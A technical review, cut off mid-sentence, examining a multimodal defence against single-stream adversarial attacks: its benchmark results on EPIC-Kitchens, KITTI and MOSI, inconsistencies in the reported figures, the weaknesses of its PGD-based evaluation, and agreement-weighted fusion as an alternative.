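On KITTI, PGD raised the detector's whole training loss, so an attack could work by hiding objects or shifting their boxes. The attacker altered the encoders' inputs, such as a finished depth map, not the physical scene or sound. The perturbation limit on KITTI was twice the limit for video on the other two benchmarks, so comparing robustness across the three benchmarks is risky.

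### The methods it had to beat

Yang and colleagues trained the undefended baselines, concatenation and mean fusion, on clean data only. They also took two methods from earlier work on faulty sensors and retrained them on single-stream attacks, so these two make the fairer comparison.

One of them is the latent ensemble layer of Kim and Ghosh. An encoder for images produces a stack of feature maps, called channels, and mean fusion averages channel 5 of the camera with channel 5 of the LiDAR, whether or not the two represent anything similar. The latent ensemble layer learns which channels to mix. If $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ are the channels of all streams in one long list, output channel $j$ is

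$$\hat z_j = \phi\Big(\sum_m w_{jm}\, z_m\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. A penalty during training pushes most of the weights $w_{jm}$ to zero, so each output draws on only a few channels. With heavy random noise in one sensor, this layer raised the car detector's worst-case precision from 47.41 to 61.97 without any special training. After training on noise in one sensor at a time, however, it scored slightly lower than plain averaging, at 68.16 against 71.65. Its weights are also the same for every input, so it cannot turn down the camera in one scene and the LiDAR in the next.

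Information-gated fusion can do this. Kim, Koh and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Deep Multi-modal Learning Based on Gated Information Fusion Network*, computed a weight between 0 and 1 for each stream at each position in the image:

$$w_i = \sigma(C_i * F + b_i).$$

Here $F$ contains the feature maps of all streams, $C_i$ is a small convolution with offset $b_i$, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the features of stream $i$ by $w_i$, joins the weighted features and mixes them with another convolution. Kim and colleagues trained it on images they had blanked out, partly covered, brightened or made noisy. When a black box covered objects in the camera image, the gated detector's precision for moderately difficult cars was 88.12, compared with 78.52 for the same detector with all gates fixed at 1.

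Like the odd-one-out classifier, the gates compute weights from all the streams. But they are trained on the task loss alone, without labels showing which stream is under attack. A single network then processes the gated streams, whereas the odd-one-out design has a separate expert for each stream that might be left out.

The last comparison is with the oracle, a two-stream model trained and tested without the attacked stream. It approximates how well a defence could perform if it always identified and discarded the attacked stream.

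### Accuracy under attack

The table gives accuracy for complete actions on EPIC-Kitchens, average precision for cars at medium difficulty on KITTI, and accuracy at telling positive from negative sentiment on MOSI. Higher is better for all three.

| Benchmark and attacked stream | Concatenation | Mean | Latent ensemble | Gating | Odd-one-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, none | 30.2 | 27.6 | 30.5 | 30.6 | 31.4 | – |
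| EPIC, video frames | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| EPIC, motion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| EPIC, sound | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| KITTI, none | 93.5 | 93.6 | 71.4 | 89.4 | 90.6 | – |
| KITTI, camera | 14.3 | 12.6 | 4.0 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| KITTI, LiDAR depth | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| KITTI, stereo depth | 3.6 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
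| MOSI, none | 79.8 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 82.0 | – |
| MOSI, sound | 56.9 | 52.6 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| MOSI, video | 51.2 | 49.4 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| MOSI, text | 39.5 | 35.5 | 58.1 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

The odd-one-out network's results were strongest on KITTI, where it lost at most 6 points on cars when any one stream was attacked. The same attacks made the undefended detectors nearly useless and roughly halved the gated detector's precision in two cases out of three. On EPIC-Kitchens, an attack on the video frames cut the odd-one-out network's accuracy nearly in half, from 31.4% to 16.8%. The oracle reached only 21.9% without the frames, so most of that loss was unavoidable for a defence that discards them, and the other 5 points were lost because the defence was imperfect.

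Under attack, accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens is much higher if the right answer only has to be among the model's top five. When the video frames were attacked, mean fusion ranked the right verb first in 0.3% of clips but had it in the top five in 58.1%. For complete actions, Yang and colleagues' supplement reports top-five accuracy of 48.9% with the odd-one-out network and 39.0% with gating. The gap in percentage points is about the same as for first-place accuracy, where the odd-one-out network did almost three times as well as gating. The attack only had to push the right action out of first place to succeed, and gating often kept enough information to rank it near the top.

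The latent ensemble layer did so badly on KITTI that it is a poor baseline there. Its precision on clean data was 22 points below concatenation's, and under the camera attack it did worse than no defence. In Kim and Ghosh's noise experiments, the same layer scored only about 2 points below averaging on clean data. They also found that training the whole network worked better than training only the fusion part. If Yang and colleagues froze the encoders for this baseline, as they did for their own method, that would have put the layer at a disadvantage.

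### Checking the headline gains

The abstract reports gains of 7.8% to 25.2% for recognizing actions, 19.7% to 48.2% for detecting objects, and 1.6% to 6.7% for judging sentiment. These are percentage-point gains over whichever of the two robust baselines did better in each test. The gains over the undefended models are much larger, for instance 86 points for detecting cars when the attack targets the stereo depth map.

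The range of gains for EPIC-Kitchens, 7.8 to 25.2 points, matches the tables. The low end is for complete actions under the motion attack, while the high end is for verbs alone under the sound attack, where accuracy rose from 21.3% to 46.5%. For complete actions, the gains run from 7.8 to 14.1 points. One gain for nouns is listed as 13.3 points but should be 12.6, because the authors subtracted the score of the weaker baseline. This error doesn't affect the range.

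Both ends of the abstract's range for KITTI are correct. The lower end is for pedestrians under the camera attack (73.9 against 54.2), and the upper end is for cars under the stereo attack (89.8 against 41.6). The range for MOSI does not match the published results of Yang and colleagues. The abstract gives 1.6 points as the smallest gain, but the smallest in their table is 2.55, on the seven-step scale under the sound attack.

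Yang and colleagues also write that their method comes within 20% of the oracle. This is true in percentage points, where the largest gap is about 10, but not always as a proportion of the oracle's score. The shortfall is 23% for actions on EPIC-Kitchens under the attack on video frames, and 25% on MOSI's seven-step scale under the text attack. For cyclists under the LiDAR attack, the odd-one-out network outscored the oracle, 85.8 to 85.3.

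A difference of half a point could easily be chance. When the team repeated the clean KITTI test on three splits of the data, the defended model's precision for cyclists was 86.2 with a standard deviation of 4.5. For cars it was 91.3 ± 2.7, compared with 92.8 ± 1.3 for the undefended model, so the small loss on clean data may not be real. The tables don't include standard deviations for accuracy under attack. That omission hardly matters for the gains on KITTI, but it makes the gains of 3 to 7 points on MOSI less certain.

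### How often it found the attacked stream

The detection rate is the share of cases in which the odd-one-out network picked the correct answer out of four. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Benchmark | No attack | Under attack, by attacked stream |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | 66.8% | Video frames 73.4%, motion 88.6%, sound 84.7% |
| KITTI | 96.2% | Camera 93.5%, LiDAR depth 98.2%, stereo depth 98.0% |
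| CMU-MOSI | 94.8% | Sound 95.3%, video 91.2%, text 86.4% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to how much information the streams share. On KITTI, all three streams record the same objects in the same places, and dropping any one of them barely lowers precision on clean data. A perturbed stream therefore contradicts two others that agree with each other. On EPIC-Kitchens, the sound of running water gives little information about which object someone is washing. If the motion and sound in a clip have little in common, it is hard to tell from them that the picture is wrong, which would explain why attacks on the video frames were the hardest to detect.

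The explanation is plausible, but the larger perturbations allowed on KITTI may also have been easier to spot. On MOSI, the text attack had the lowest detection rate and was the only one that replaced a word instead of adding a PGD perturbation. A sentence with one word replaced is still made of ordinary words, so the change may be harder to detect in the embedding than a PGD perturbation. Text is also the most informative stream on MOSI, so the other two provide a weaker check on it.

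### Why false alarms on clean clips cost so little

On EPIC-Kitchens, the network wrongly flagged a stream in 33.2% of clean clips. The high share of attacked clips in training probably contributed to this. Even so, its accuracy on clean clips was 31.4%, slightly higher than the 30.2% achieved with concatenation.

A false alarm on a clean clip reduces accuracy only slightly because it removes good data and lets in nothing bad. If the classifier wrongly flags the sound, most of the weight goes to the expert that reads the frames and the motion, both of which are clean. Standard two-stream models reach between 21.9% and 25.6% on this benchmark, and their average of about 23.8% is 6.4 points lower than with all three streams. If accuracy fell by that much on a third of the clips, overall accuracy would fall by only about 2 points.

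Even this estimate is probably too high. When a flag only narrowly beats "none", the expert that reads all the streams still gets a good deal of weight. The false alarms may also fall mainly on clips in which one stream is unhelpful, so that dropping it does little harm. The larger fusion network and the extra training could have made up for any remaining loss.

Wrong flags do their real harm during an attack, so a designer who looked only at clean accuracy would not notice a poor detector.

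### What happens with a worse detector

Yang and colleagues ran the defence with three versions of the detector to see how much it matters. One was random, so its flags carried no information. Another compared the predictions of separate single-stream models, using, for example, the differences between their bounding boxes and confidence scores on KITTI. Yang and colleagues call these inputs aligned features because they have the same format for every stream. The standard version used the encoders' embeddings, called unaligned features.

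| Benchmark and attacked stream | Random detector | Compares predictions (aligned) | Reads embeddings (unaligned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, none | 30.1 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| EPIC, video frames | 0.0 | 13.1 | 16.8 |
| EPIC, motion | 0.0 | 16.7 | 22.1 |
| EPIC, sound | 0.0 | 13.8 | 22.1 |
| KITTI, none | 90.1 | 90.2 | 90.6 |
| KITTI, camera | 17.9 | 77.6 | 85.1 |
| KITTI, LiDAR depth | 1.8 | 83.1 | 87.8 |
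| KITTI, stereo depth | 1.1 | 80.0 | 89.8 |
| MOSI, none | 75.4 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| MOSI, sound | 74.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| MOSI, video | 61.7 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| MOSI, text | 63.0 | 60.7 | 66.1 |

(For the EPIC motion attack, the supplement's comparison of detectors prints 21.1 for the standard version. The main results and another table in the supplement have 22.1.)

On EPIC-Kitchens and KITTI, the model with a random detector was about as vulnerable as one with no defence, so the extra experts and larger fusion network do not protect the model without a working detector. The detector does not have to be very accurate. On EPIC-Kitchens, the version that compared predictions identified the attacked stream in only 41% to 55% of attacks, but its accuracy was still higher than that of both robust baselines for all three streams.

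On MOSI, by contrast, the random detector did slightly better than the trained one under the sound attack. Under the text attack, concatenation scored 39.5%, the random detector 63.0% and the trained detector 66.1%. Nearly nine tenths of the improvement over concatenation therefore came without any useful detection, presumably from training the fusion part on attacked data. Sound is the least informative stream on MOSI, and the model with the random detector seems to have learned to largely ignore it, since attacking the sound lowered its accuracy by less than 1 point. This came with a loss of accuracy on clean data, where it scored 6.6 points lower than the model with the trained detector.

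On MOSI, a working detector added 8 points in the two-way task under the video attack. On the seven-step scale, it added about 7 points under the video attack and 5 under the text attack. But the headline gain on this benchmark combines the effects of better detection and adversarial training, and detection contributed nothing in the two-way task under the sound attack.

On every benchmark, the version that reads embeddings detected attacks more often than the version that compares predictions. The difference was greatest for the motion attack on EPIC-Kitchens, where the detection rates were 88.6% and 41.3%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the embeddings contain useful context that is missing from the predictions. They may be right, but the classifier may also be recognising traces of PGD in the embeddings. A detection rate of 89% is surprisingly high for a benchmark whose streams share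 so little, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The published comparisons also don't show why the odd-one-out network beats gating. Unlike a gated network, it is trained with labelled attacks and uses leave-one-out experts. Training the same experts with a gate that receives no labels, or training an ordinary gate with the labels, could separate the two effects, but the comparisons include neither test.

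Detection rates also do not fully predict accuracy. On KITTI, the version that compares predictions identified 90.4% of stereo attacks, but its precision for cyclists was only 44.9. The standard version reached 84.7 with a detection rate less than 8 points higher. The few missed attacks may lower precision a great deal, or the correct detections may have lower confidence scores and let more of the attacked stream through.

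### Replications and later comparisons

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of these results or an independent test of the odd-one-out network against a new attack, so the evidence for the defence comes from one team. The 2024 review *A Survey on Safe Multi-Modal Learning System* describes the method as a way to detect inconsistency between streams but adds no measurements.

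Other researchers have confirmed the weakness the defence is meant to fix. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021) found that a second input gave a camera-and-LiDAR detector only limited protection against attacks on the image, and that changing the fusion layer or the training loss did not seem to solve the problem. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacked such detectors through the camera alone, although LiDAR is usually the more important sensor for finding objects in three dimensions. In one attack, a patch attached to a car kept the detector from finding the car.

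Later defences mostly take other routes, and their results can't be set beside those in the tables above. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, a different team from the one behind the odd-one-out network, studied models with two streams, such as vision and sound. They derived a lower bound on the size of perturbation that can change the model's answer. For an attack on stream 1, the bound is

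$$\frac{c_1 \zeta_1 + c_2 \zeta_2 + \beta}{c_1 \tau_1}.$$

Here $\zeta_i$ is the margin by which stream $i$ favours the right answer, $c_i$ is the stream's weight in the decision, $\tau_i$ is how fast the margin can change with the input, and $\beta$ is a constant. If the model relies heavily on stream 1 and that stream is fragile, $c_1 \tau_1$ is large and a small attack on the stream is enough to change the decision. The training method enlarges the margin of the less reliable stream and rebalances the weights. It does not try to identify the attacked stream, which would be impossible from disagreement alone with only two streams.

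*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* adds a training penalty that is largest for the streams where an attack can raise the loss fastest. It reports robustness gains of 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% on three datasets, but it perturbs the encoded features instead of the raw inputs. It builds on faster forms of adversarial training. Its review of earlier defences does not mention the odd-one-out network.

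*MMCert* (2024) gives a provable minimum performance against any attack that changes no more than a set number of elements per stream, rather than testing particular attacks. It draws many random samples of the elements in each stream, makes a prediction from each sample and combines the results. The paper compares this method with randomized ablation, a certified defence designed for models with a single input.

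*MER-DG* (2026) reports the closest later test on the same data. It evaluates models on EPIC-Kitchens video and sound after adding random noise to one encoder's features or setting them to zero. Its training method reduced the accuracy loss in every case. But the experiment included no attacker, and random noise is a much weaker test than PGD.

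## How far the single-stream results can be trusted

Almost all the evidence for the odd-one-out network comes from one attack method, ten-step PGD, and ten steps are few by the standards researchers had already set out in 2019. Yang and colleagues also tried three other attacks on EPIC-Kitchens, and the defence still ranked first. On MOSI, they compared it with adversarial training of the whole network, but that comparison contains a result that a worst-case attack cannot produce.

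### Three more attacks on EPIC-Kitchens

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Yang and colleagues computed the perturbation on a classifier that takes only the attacked stream and shares that stream's encoder with the full network. This attacker knows nothing about the fusion layer or the other two streams. A feature-level attack bypasses the encoder and changes the embedding directly, and here the size of the change is limited to 3. A targeted attack pushes the network towards a particular wrong answer, here the verb and noun of another randomly chosen clip.

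The table gives accuracy for complete actions, in percent.

| Attack and stream | Concatenation | Gating | Odd-one-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, video frames | 0.3 | 22.7 | 24.5 | 21.9 |
| Transfer, motion | 0.1 | 25.2 | 25.6 | 23.8 |
| Transfer, sound | 0.4 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 25.6 |
| Feature-level, video frames | 0.0 | 6.7 | 20.8 | 21.9 |
| Feature-level, motion | 0.0 | 14.2 | 22.7 | 23.8 |
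| Feature-level, sound | 0.0 | 7.6 | 23.5 | 25.6 |
| Targeted, video frames | 2.0 | 9.3 | 17.5 | 21.9 |
| Targeted, motion | 2.6 | 19.5 | 24.5 | 23.8 |
| Targeted, sound | 2.6 | 11.8 | 27.7 | 25.6 |

The odd-one-out network beat every other defence in all nine tests. Its lead over gating was between 5 and 16 points under the feature-level and targeted attacks, but less than 2 points under the transfer attack. Gating is therefore nearly as good against an attacker who doesn't know the defence. The undefended network failed almost completely even under the transfer attack, so an attacker can defeat it without knowing anything about the fusion layer.

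Clean accuracies in the transfer test match the main results exactly, but gating's clean accuracy changes from 30.6% to 26.6% in the feature-level test and 31.9% in the targeted test. The undefended models' clean scores stay the same throughout, so the team probably retrained the robust models for each of these two attacks. If so, those two tests show how well each method learns to resist an attack it has trained on, and only the transfer test, the weakest of the three, shows how well an already trained network resists an unfamiliar attack.

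The feature-level attack was also milder than it sounds. It reduced accuracy to 20.8% when it targeted the video frames, while ordinary PGD on the frames reduced it to 16.8%. Direct access to the embedding should help an attacker, so either the limit of 3 ruled out some embeddings that PGD could reach through the encoder, or the retraining helped the defence. For the targeted attack, the published scores count only how often the network gave the right answer, not how often it gave the answer the attacker wanted. (As printed, the formula for this attack would make the chosen answer less likely. The undefended models' low scores suggest that the mistake is only in the text.)

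### Why the oracle is not an upper limit

Under the transfer attack on the video frames, the odd-one-out network scored 24.5% and the oracle 21.9%. This gap is probably not due to chance, because gating also beat the oracle on all three streams.

The oracle scores that Yang and colleagues call an "empirical upper bound" come from ordinary two-stream models on clean data. A defence could beat them by getting useful information from the attacked stream or by fusing the other two streams better than a standard model does. A perturbation that fools one classifier can leave useful information in the embedding, which a different fusion network may still be able to read. The leave-one-out experts may also be better than standard two-stream models, since they belong to a larger fusion network with extra training. The whole defended network beat the oracle by 2.6 points here, but beat concatenation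 by only 1.2 points on clean clips. That hints that the attacked frames still helped, though the published figures can't separate the two effects.

The gap to the oracle is a poor measure of how much room remains for improvement. A perturbation of 8/256 barely changes how a video looks, so a person could still recognise the action. A network with more robust encoders might recognise it too, and score well above 21.9% when the frames are attacked.

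### A model that does better under attack

End-to-end adversarial training, which trains the encoders too, is the obvious way to make them sturdier. Yang and colleagues compared it with the odd-one-out method on MOSI. These are the two methods' accuracies at telling positive from negative reviews:

| Training method | Clean | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
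| End-to-end adversarial training | 61.23% | 74.38% | 70.34% | 69.94% |
| Odd-one-out network | 82.03% | 73.18% | 69.94% | 66.13% |

The paper concludes that its method gains over 20 points on clean data and loses a little robustness. But the adversarially trained model scores higher under every attack than on clean data, and 13 points higher when the attack is on the sound.

A worst-case attack can't have this effect, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged ($\delta = 0$). The highest loss within any size limit is therefore at least as high as the loss on the clean input. If the model gives the right answer a probability below one half on a clean review, the worst perturbation leaves it below one half. With two possible answers, accuracy under a worst-case attack therefore can't exceed clean accuracy.

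According to the guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), an attack is probably flawed if it succeeds less often when the size limit grows. Clean data is the case where the limit is zero. A similar anomaly exposed a problem with a later defence called Sabre. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that Sabre's reported accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under a single-step attack. According to the paper's subtitle, fixing one line of code breaks the defence.

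Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that models trained on single-step attacks sometimes scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. The attack used the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the model learned to infer the label from the resulting pattern. The effect disappeared with attacks of several steps, so it doesn't easily explain results from ten-step PGD or from an attack that replaces words.

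The model may have done badly on clean reviews because it trained only on attacked ones. If so, the attack was too weak, since leaving the input unaltered would have hurt the model more, and the true accuracy under attack is at most 61.23% for each stream. The odd-one-out network would then also be ahead on robustness, if its own scores are right. Alternatively, the clean score may be a mistake, in which case adversarial training could be much stronger than it appears, and the 20-point advantage could shrink or vanish. If the fault is in the attack code, the odd-one-out scores on MOSI are also in doubt. The comparison supports neither method until someone repeats the experiment.

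### What ten steps of PGD establish

A successful PGD attack proves that the network fails on that example, but a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust there. Accuracy under PGD is therefore only an upper limit on true robustness, which can be much lower.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined a group of image classifiers that vote together. Accuracy was 48% under the ten-step attack used in the original evaluation. A better-tuned 250-step attack lowered this to 10%, and repeated runs combined with a different kind of attack lowered it to zero. But longer attacks don't always reduce accuracy this much. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes an adversarially trained image classifier whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack ran for 100 steps.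 Its accuracy was 52.9% in an outside test that used 1,000 random restarts on a subset of the images.

No one knows which of these cases the odd-one-out network resembles. Its fusion layer is trained on attacks against the current model, as the second classifier was, but its encoders are not. Its training and testing also used the same ten-step attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against this, because a defence can adapt to one attack without becoming robust in general. In an extreme example, at the largest perturbation size, the ImageNet model of Kurakin and colleagues had 73.9% accuracy under a single-step attack like the one used in training, but 1.5% under the many-step version.

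| What the guidelines ask for | What the odd-one-out tests included |
|---|---|
| Attacker knows the whole defence | Yes, in the main results |
| Attacks unlike the one used in training | Transfer attack, on EPIC-Kitchens only |
| Enough steps that doubling them changes nothing (often 100 or 1,000 for images) | Ten steps, with no check |
| At least ten random starting points | Not reported |
| An attack that doesn't rely on gradients | Only word replacement, for the text on MOSI |
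| Accuracy over a range of size limits | Not reported |

The results also depend on which loss the attack tries to raise. Yang and colleagues attacked the whole defended network through its ordinary task loss. This is a sound starting point, and Tramèr and colleagues advise against adding terms unless they are needed. But an attack on a defence with a built-in detector may need them, because evading the detector and changing the answer can require different changes to the input. A full evaluation would try the plain loss and losses aimed at the detector, and count an example as robust only if it withstands all of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring each image by the best attack against it.

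The same rule applies to the choice of stream. A single-source attacker may perturb any one stream, and can choose a different one for each example. The published scores are averages for one stream at a time. On MOSI the odd-one-out network survived 73.18% of sound attacks, 69.94% of video attacks and 66.13% of text attacks. The share of reviews that survive all three is at most 66.13%. It could be as low as 9.25%, if the failures hardly overlap:

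$$73.18 + 69.94 + 66.13 - 200 = 9.25.$$

The true figure is probably much nearer the top of this range, because some reviews are hard whichever stream is attacked. On EPIC-Kitchens, the same reasoning gives a range of 0% to 16.8%.

### The record of detectors

Past detectors of attacked inputs give reason for caution. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of them and defeated them all. Two closely resembled the odd-one-out network because they used a neural network trained on attacked images to recognise them, and one of these gave the classifier an extra output for "attacked". On handwritten digits, both caught about 98% of attacks by someone unaware of the detector, but none by an attacker who knew about it. The informed attacker's perturbations only had to be about 10% larger than without a detector.

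Those two detectors learned from a fixed set of attacks on an undefended model. The odd-one-out network trains against attacks on itself, which is a real improvement but doesn't guarantee robustness. By 2020 almost all new defences came with tests against attackers who knew the defence, yet Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all thirteen they examined. They note that training on weak attacks leaves a model open to stronger ones.

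One of the thirteen defenses detected attacks by transcribing part of a speech recording and checking whether the result matched the start of the full transcript. The new attack evaded it every time, with a median distortion of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 units for a system without the detector. But both transcripts came from the same recording, so the attacker could influence both. An attacker who controls only one stream of a multimodal network has to make it agree with streams they can't change.

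*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to doubt strong detectors. If a detector classifies a clean input correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every perturbed version up to size $\epsilon$, it can serve as a classifier that withstands perturbations up to $\epsilon/2$. The classifier uses the detector's answer when the detector accepts the input. Otherwise, it searches within $\epsilon/2$ for an input that the detector accepts and uses that answer. The search always succeeds because the clean original, which the detector accepts, is within $\epsilon/2$. Any input it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the answer is correct.

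The search is far too slow for practical use, but researchers know of no way to gain robustness from extra computation alone. Claiming robust detection is therefore about as ambitious as making the matching claim about classification. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the implied classifier would have been far better than any known one. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy at a perturbation size where the best classifier reached 30%.

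The same calculation raises no alarm about the odd-one-out network. Tramèr estimates a detector's robust accuracy by subtracting its false alarms, its misses and its errors on clean data from 100%. For video attacks on MOSI that gives

$$100 - 5.2 - 8.8 - 18.0 = 68.0\%.$$

A model that ignores the video scores 73.36%, so the detection rate does not imply an unattainable score. The record of older single-image detectors may be too pessimistic a guide here, because those detectors have no clean stream to use instead.

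### Disagreement or traces of the attack

The protection the clean streams give depends on whether the odd-one-out network compares the streams or only detects traces of PGD in one embedding, such as unusually large values.

A network that relies on traces of the perturbation has the same weakness as the older detectors. An informed attacker would need a perturbation that leaves no traces, and the clean streams would not prevent this. If the network relies on disagreement between streams, the attacker has to make the attacked stream's embedding agree with the clean streams and still produce a wrong answer. These aims conflict when the streams share most of the relevant information, as on KITTI, and conflict less on EPIC-Kitchens.

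The published detection rates fit both explanations, because in every test where one stream disagreed with the others, that stream was also the one under attack. The swap test suggested earlier, which replaces one stream with a clean stream from another sample, would distinguish between the two explanations.

| Test clip | Network that compares streams | Network that looks for traces |
|---|---|---|
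| Clean sound from another clip | Flags the sound | Answers "none" |
| Matching streams, sound attacked | Flags the sound | Flags the sound |
| Streams from three different clips, sound attacked | Has no majority to compare with | Flags the sound |

The swapped sound would have to come from a clearly different action. KITTI would give a cleaner test, because a depth map from another street doesn't fit the image. If the network failed to flag swapped streams, that wouldn't prove it doesn't compare them. The loss of Yang and colleagues never includes a clean stream that doesn't match, so the network may have learned to compare streams but react only to the kind of mismatch that PGD causes. The failure would still matter in practice, because an attacker could replace the sound with an ordinary recording. Training on swapped streams might fix this, but with more false alarms on clips whose streams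 naturally have little in common.

The transfer test is weak evidence against the narrowest form of the trace explanation. The trained network withstood perturbations computed on a different model, so it can't depend entirely on marks specific to attacks on itself. But those perturbations also came from gradients and may leave similar marks, and the team reports no detection rates for them.

### Inconsistency that a model encodes but may not use

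Other research shows that neural networks can represent disagreement between clean inputs. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) studied four vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each. They paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked the models to report the content of one or the other.

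The team then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict whether picture and caption match. On one dataset of everyday objects, the probes' accuracy approached 100% in the last layers of all four models. The probes also worked on pairs of objects absent from their training data, particularly in the middle layers, so they had not just memorised which labels go together. They could not have been detecting traces of PGD, because no attack was used.

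The probe results show that the information is present, but not that the models use it. The researchers train the probe separately, so it can pick up a signal that does not affect the model's answer. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and the models' behaviour supports their caution. When Qwen2.5-VL, one of the four models, had to name the object in small pictures with false captions, it was right only 34.5% of the time. Across the four models, most wrong answers named the object from the input that the question was not about.

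Changing a model's internal activity gives better evidence of what it uses. An attention head is a small component that moves information between parts of the input. When the team multiplied one head's output by ten, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the same pictures rose from 34.5% to 44.5%. The head therefore influences which input the model reports, but the experiment doesn't show that the head responds to the mismatch. Researchers could test that by removing the mismatch signal from the activations and checking whether the answers change.

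The odd-one-out network certainly uses its detector's output, because that output sets the fusion weights. What the detector responds to is uncertain. A probe alone would not resolve this, because a probe trained to tell attacked embeddings from clean ones could succeed by using the same traces as the detector.

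## Weighting each stream by its agreement with the others

The odd-one-out network has to learn from attacked examples, and it may learn only the traces those attacks leave. A fusion layer can discount a disagreeing stream without such a classifier by measuring how far each stream's prediction lies from the others and giving more weight to the streams that lie close to the rest. In its plain form this rule needs no training, but it cannot choose between two streams, and it gives little weight to a stream that is right when the others are wrong. Researchers have therefore combined agreement with other signals, such as confidence or past accuracy, or replaced it with them. The six systems described here were tested with missing sensors, random noise, swapped inputs or wrong training labels, but not with a worst-case attack such as PGD.

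### The rule and a worked example

Let $p_i$ be the probabilities that stream $i$'s own model gives to the possible answers. The total variation distance $D$ between two predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. With two possible answers, it is just the difference between the two probabilities of the first answer. The rule takes each stream's mean distance from the others and turns it into a weight:

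$$d_i = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} D(p_i, p_j), \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(-d_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(-d_j/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how severe the rule is. A small $\tau$ puts nearly all the weight on the most central stream, and a large one brings the result close to a plain average. With three streams and $\tau = 0.1$, the calculation looks like this:

| Stream | Prediction | Mean distance $d_i$ | $\exp(-d_i/\tau)$ | Weight |
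|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.45 | 0.0111 | 0.37 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.0183 | 0.61 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.75 | 0.0006 | 0.02 |

The weighted prediction gives the first answer a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for the plain average. At $\tau = 1$, stream 3 would still have a weight of 0.27, and the probability would be 0.65.

Suppose an attacker controls stream 3, knows the rule and can make the stream produce any prediction. The most damaging prediction against the plain average is the most extreme one, (0, 1), which lowers the result to 0.57. The same prediction leaves the agreement rule's result at 0.83, because the stream loses almost all its weight. The most damaging prediction against the agreement rule is a moderate one, about (0.6, 0.4), which lowers the result only to 0.79. The rule therefore limits the harm well in this example, but a test that used only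 extreme predictions would make it look slightly better than it is.

The limit depends on the clean streams agreeing. Suppose the three streams give the first answer, which is correct, probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The rule outputs 0.80. If an attacker moves the third stream from 0.8 to 0.1, the second stream becomes the most central and the weights become 0.06, 0.77 and 0.17. The first stream, the only one that still gives the correct answer a high probability, now has little effect, and the output falls to 0.38. A plain average would have given 0.47, so here the rule makes the attack more effective.

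### Why two streams need another signal

With two streams, $d_1$ and $d_2$ both equal $D(p_1, p_2)$, so both weights are one half, whatever the predictions or temperature. As with the two chronometers, a disagreement doesn't show which stream is wrong. This matters in practice because many driving systems combine only a camera and a LiDAR.

Confidence is an unreliable tie-breaker because it depends only on how concentrated a stream's own prediction is, not on whether the other streams agree. A perturbed stream can be confidently wrong, and an attack that raises the loss tends to make it so. In the worked example, stream 3 is exactly as confident as stream 1. A common measure of uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first answer. Weighting each stream by the inverse of this measure gives weights of 0.39, 0.22 and 0.39 and a result of 0.57, which is worse than the plain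 average.

Confidence scores can also be misleading without an attacker, because separately trained models don't produce them on the same scale. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an object detector with three decoders, one for camera features, one for LiDAR features and one for both. Running all three and keeping the output with the highest confidence score gave a mean average precision of 33.4 on clean data, compared with 70.3 for a single joint decoder.

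### Agreement combined with past accuracy

CONFER, a system for recognising emotions from the face, the voice, brain activity (EEG) and other bodily signals, is the closest of the six to the plain rule. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONFER*, give each stream an expert that outputs a probability $\mu_m$, for example that the person feels good. The expert's uncertainty is $\mu_m(1-\mu_m)$, divided by that stream's usual value to give $\tilde u_m$. Its reliability is $c_m = r_m \exp(-\tilde u_m)$, where $r_m$ is the expert's accuracy on people left out of its training. The compatibility of two experts is

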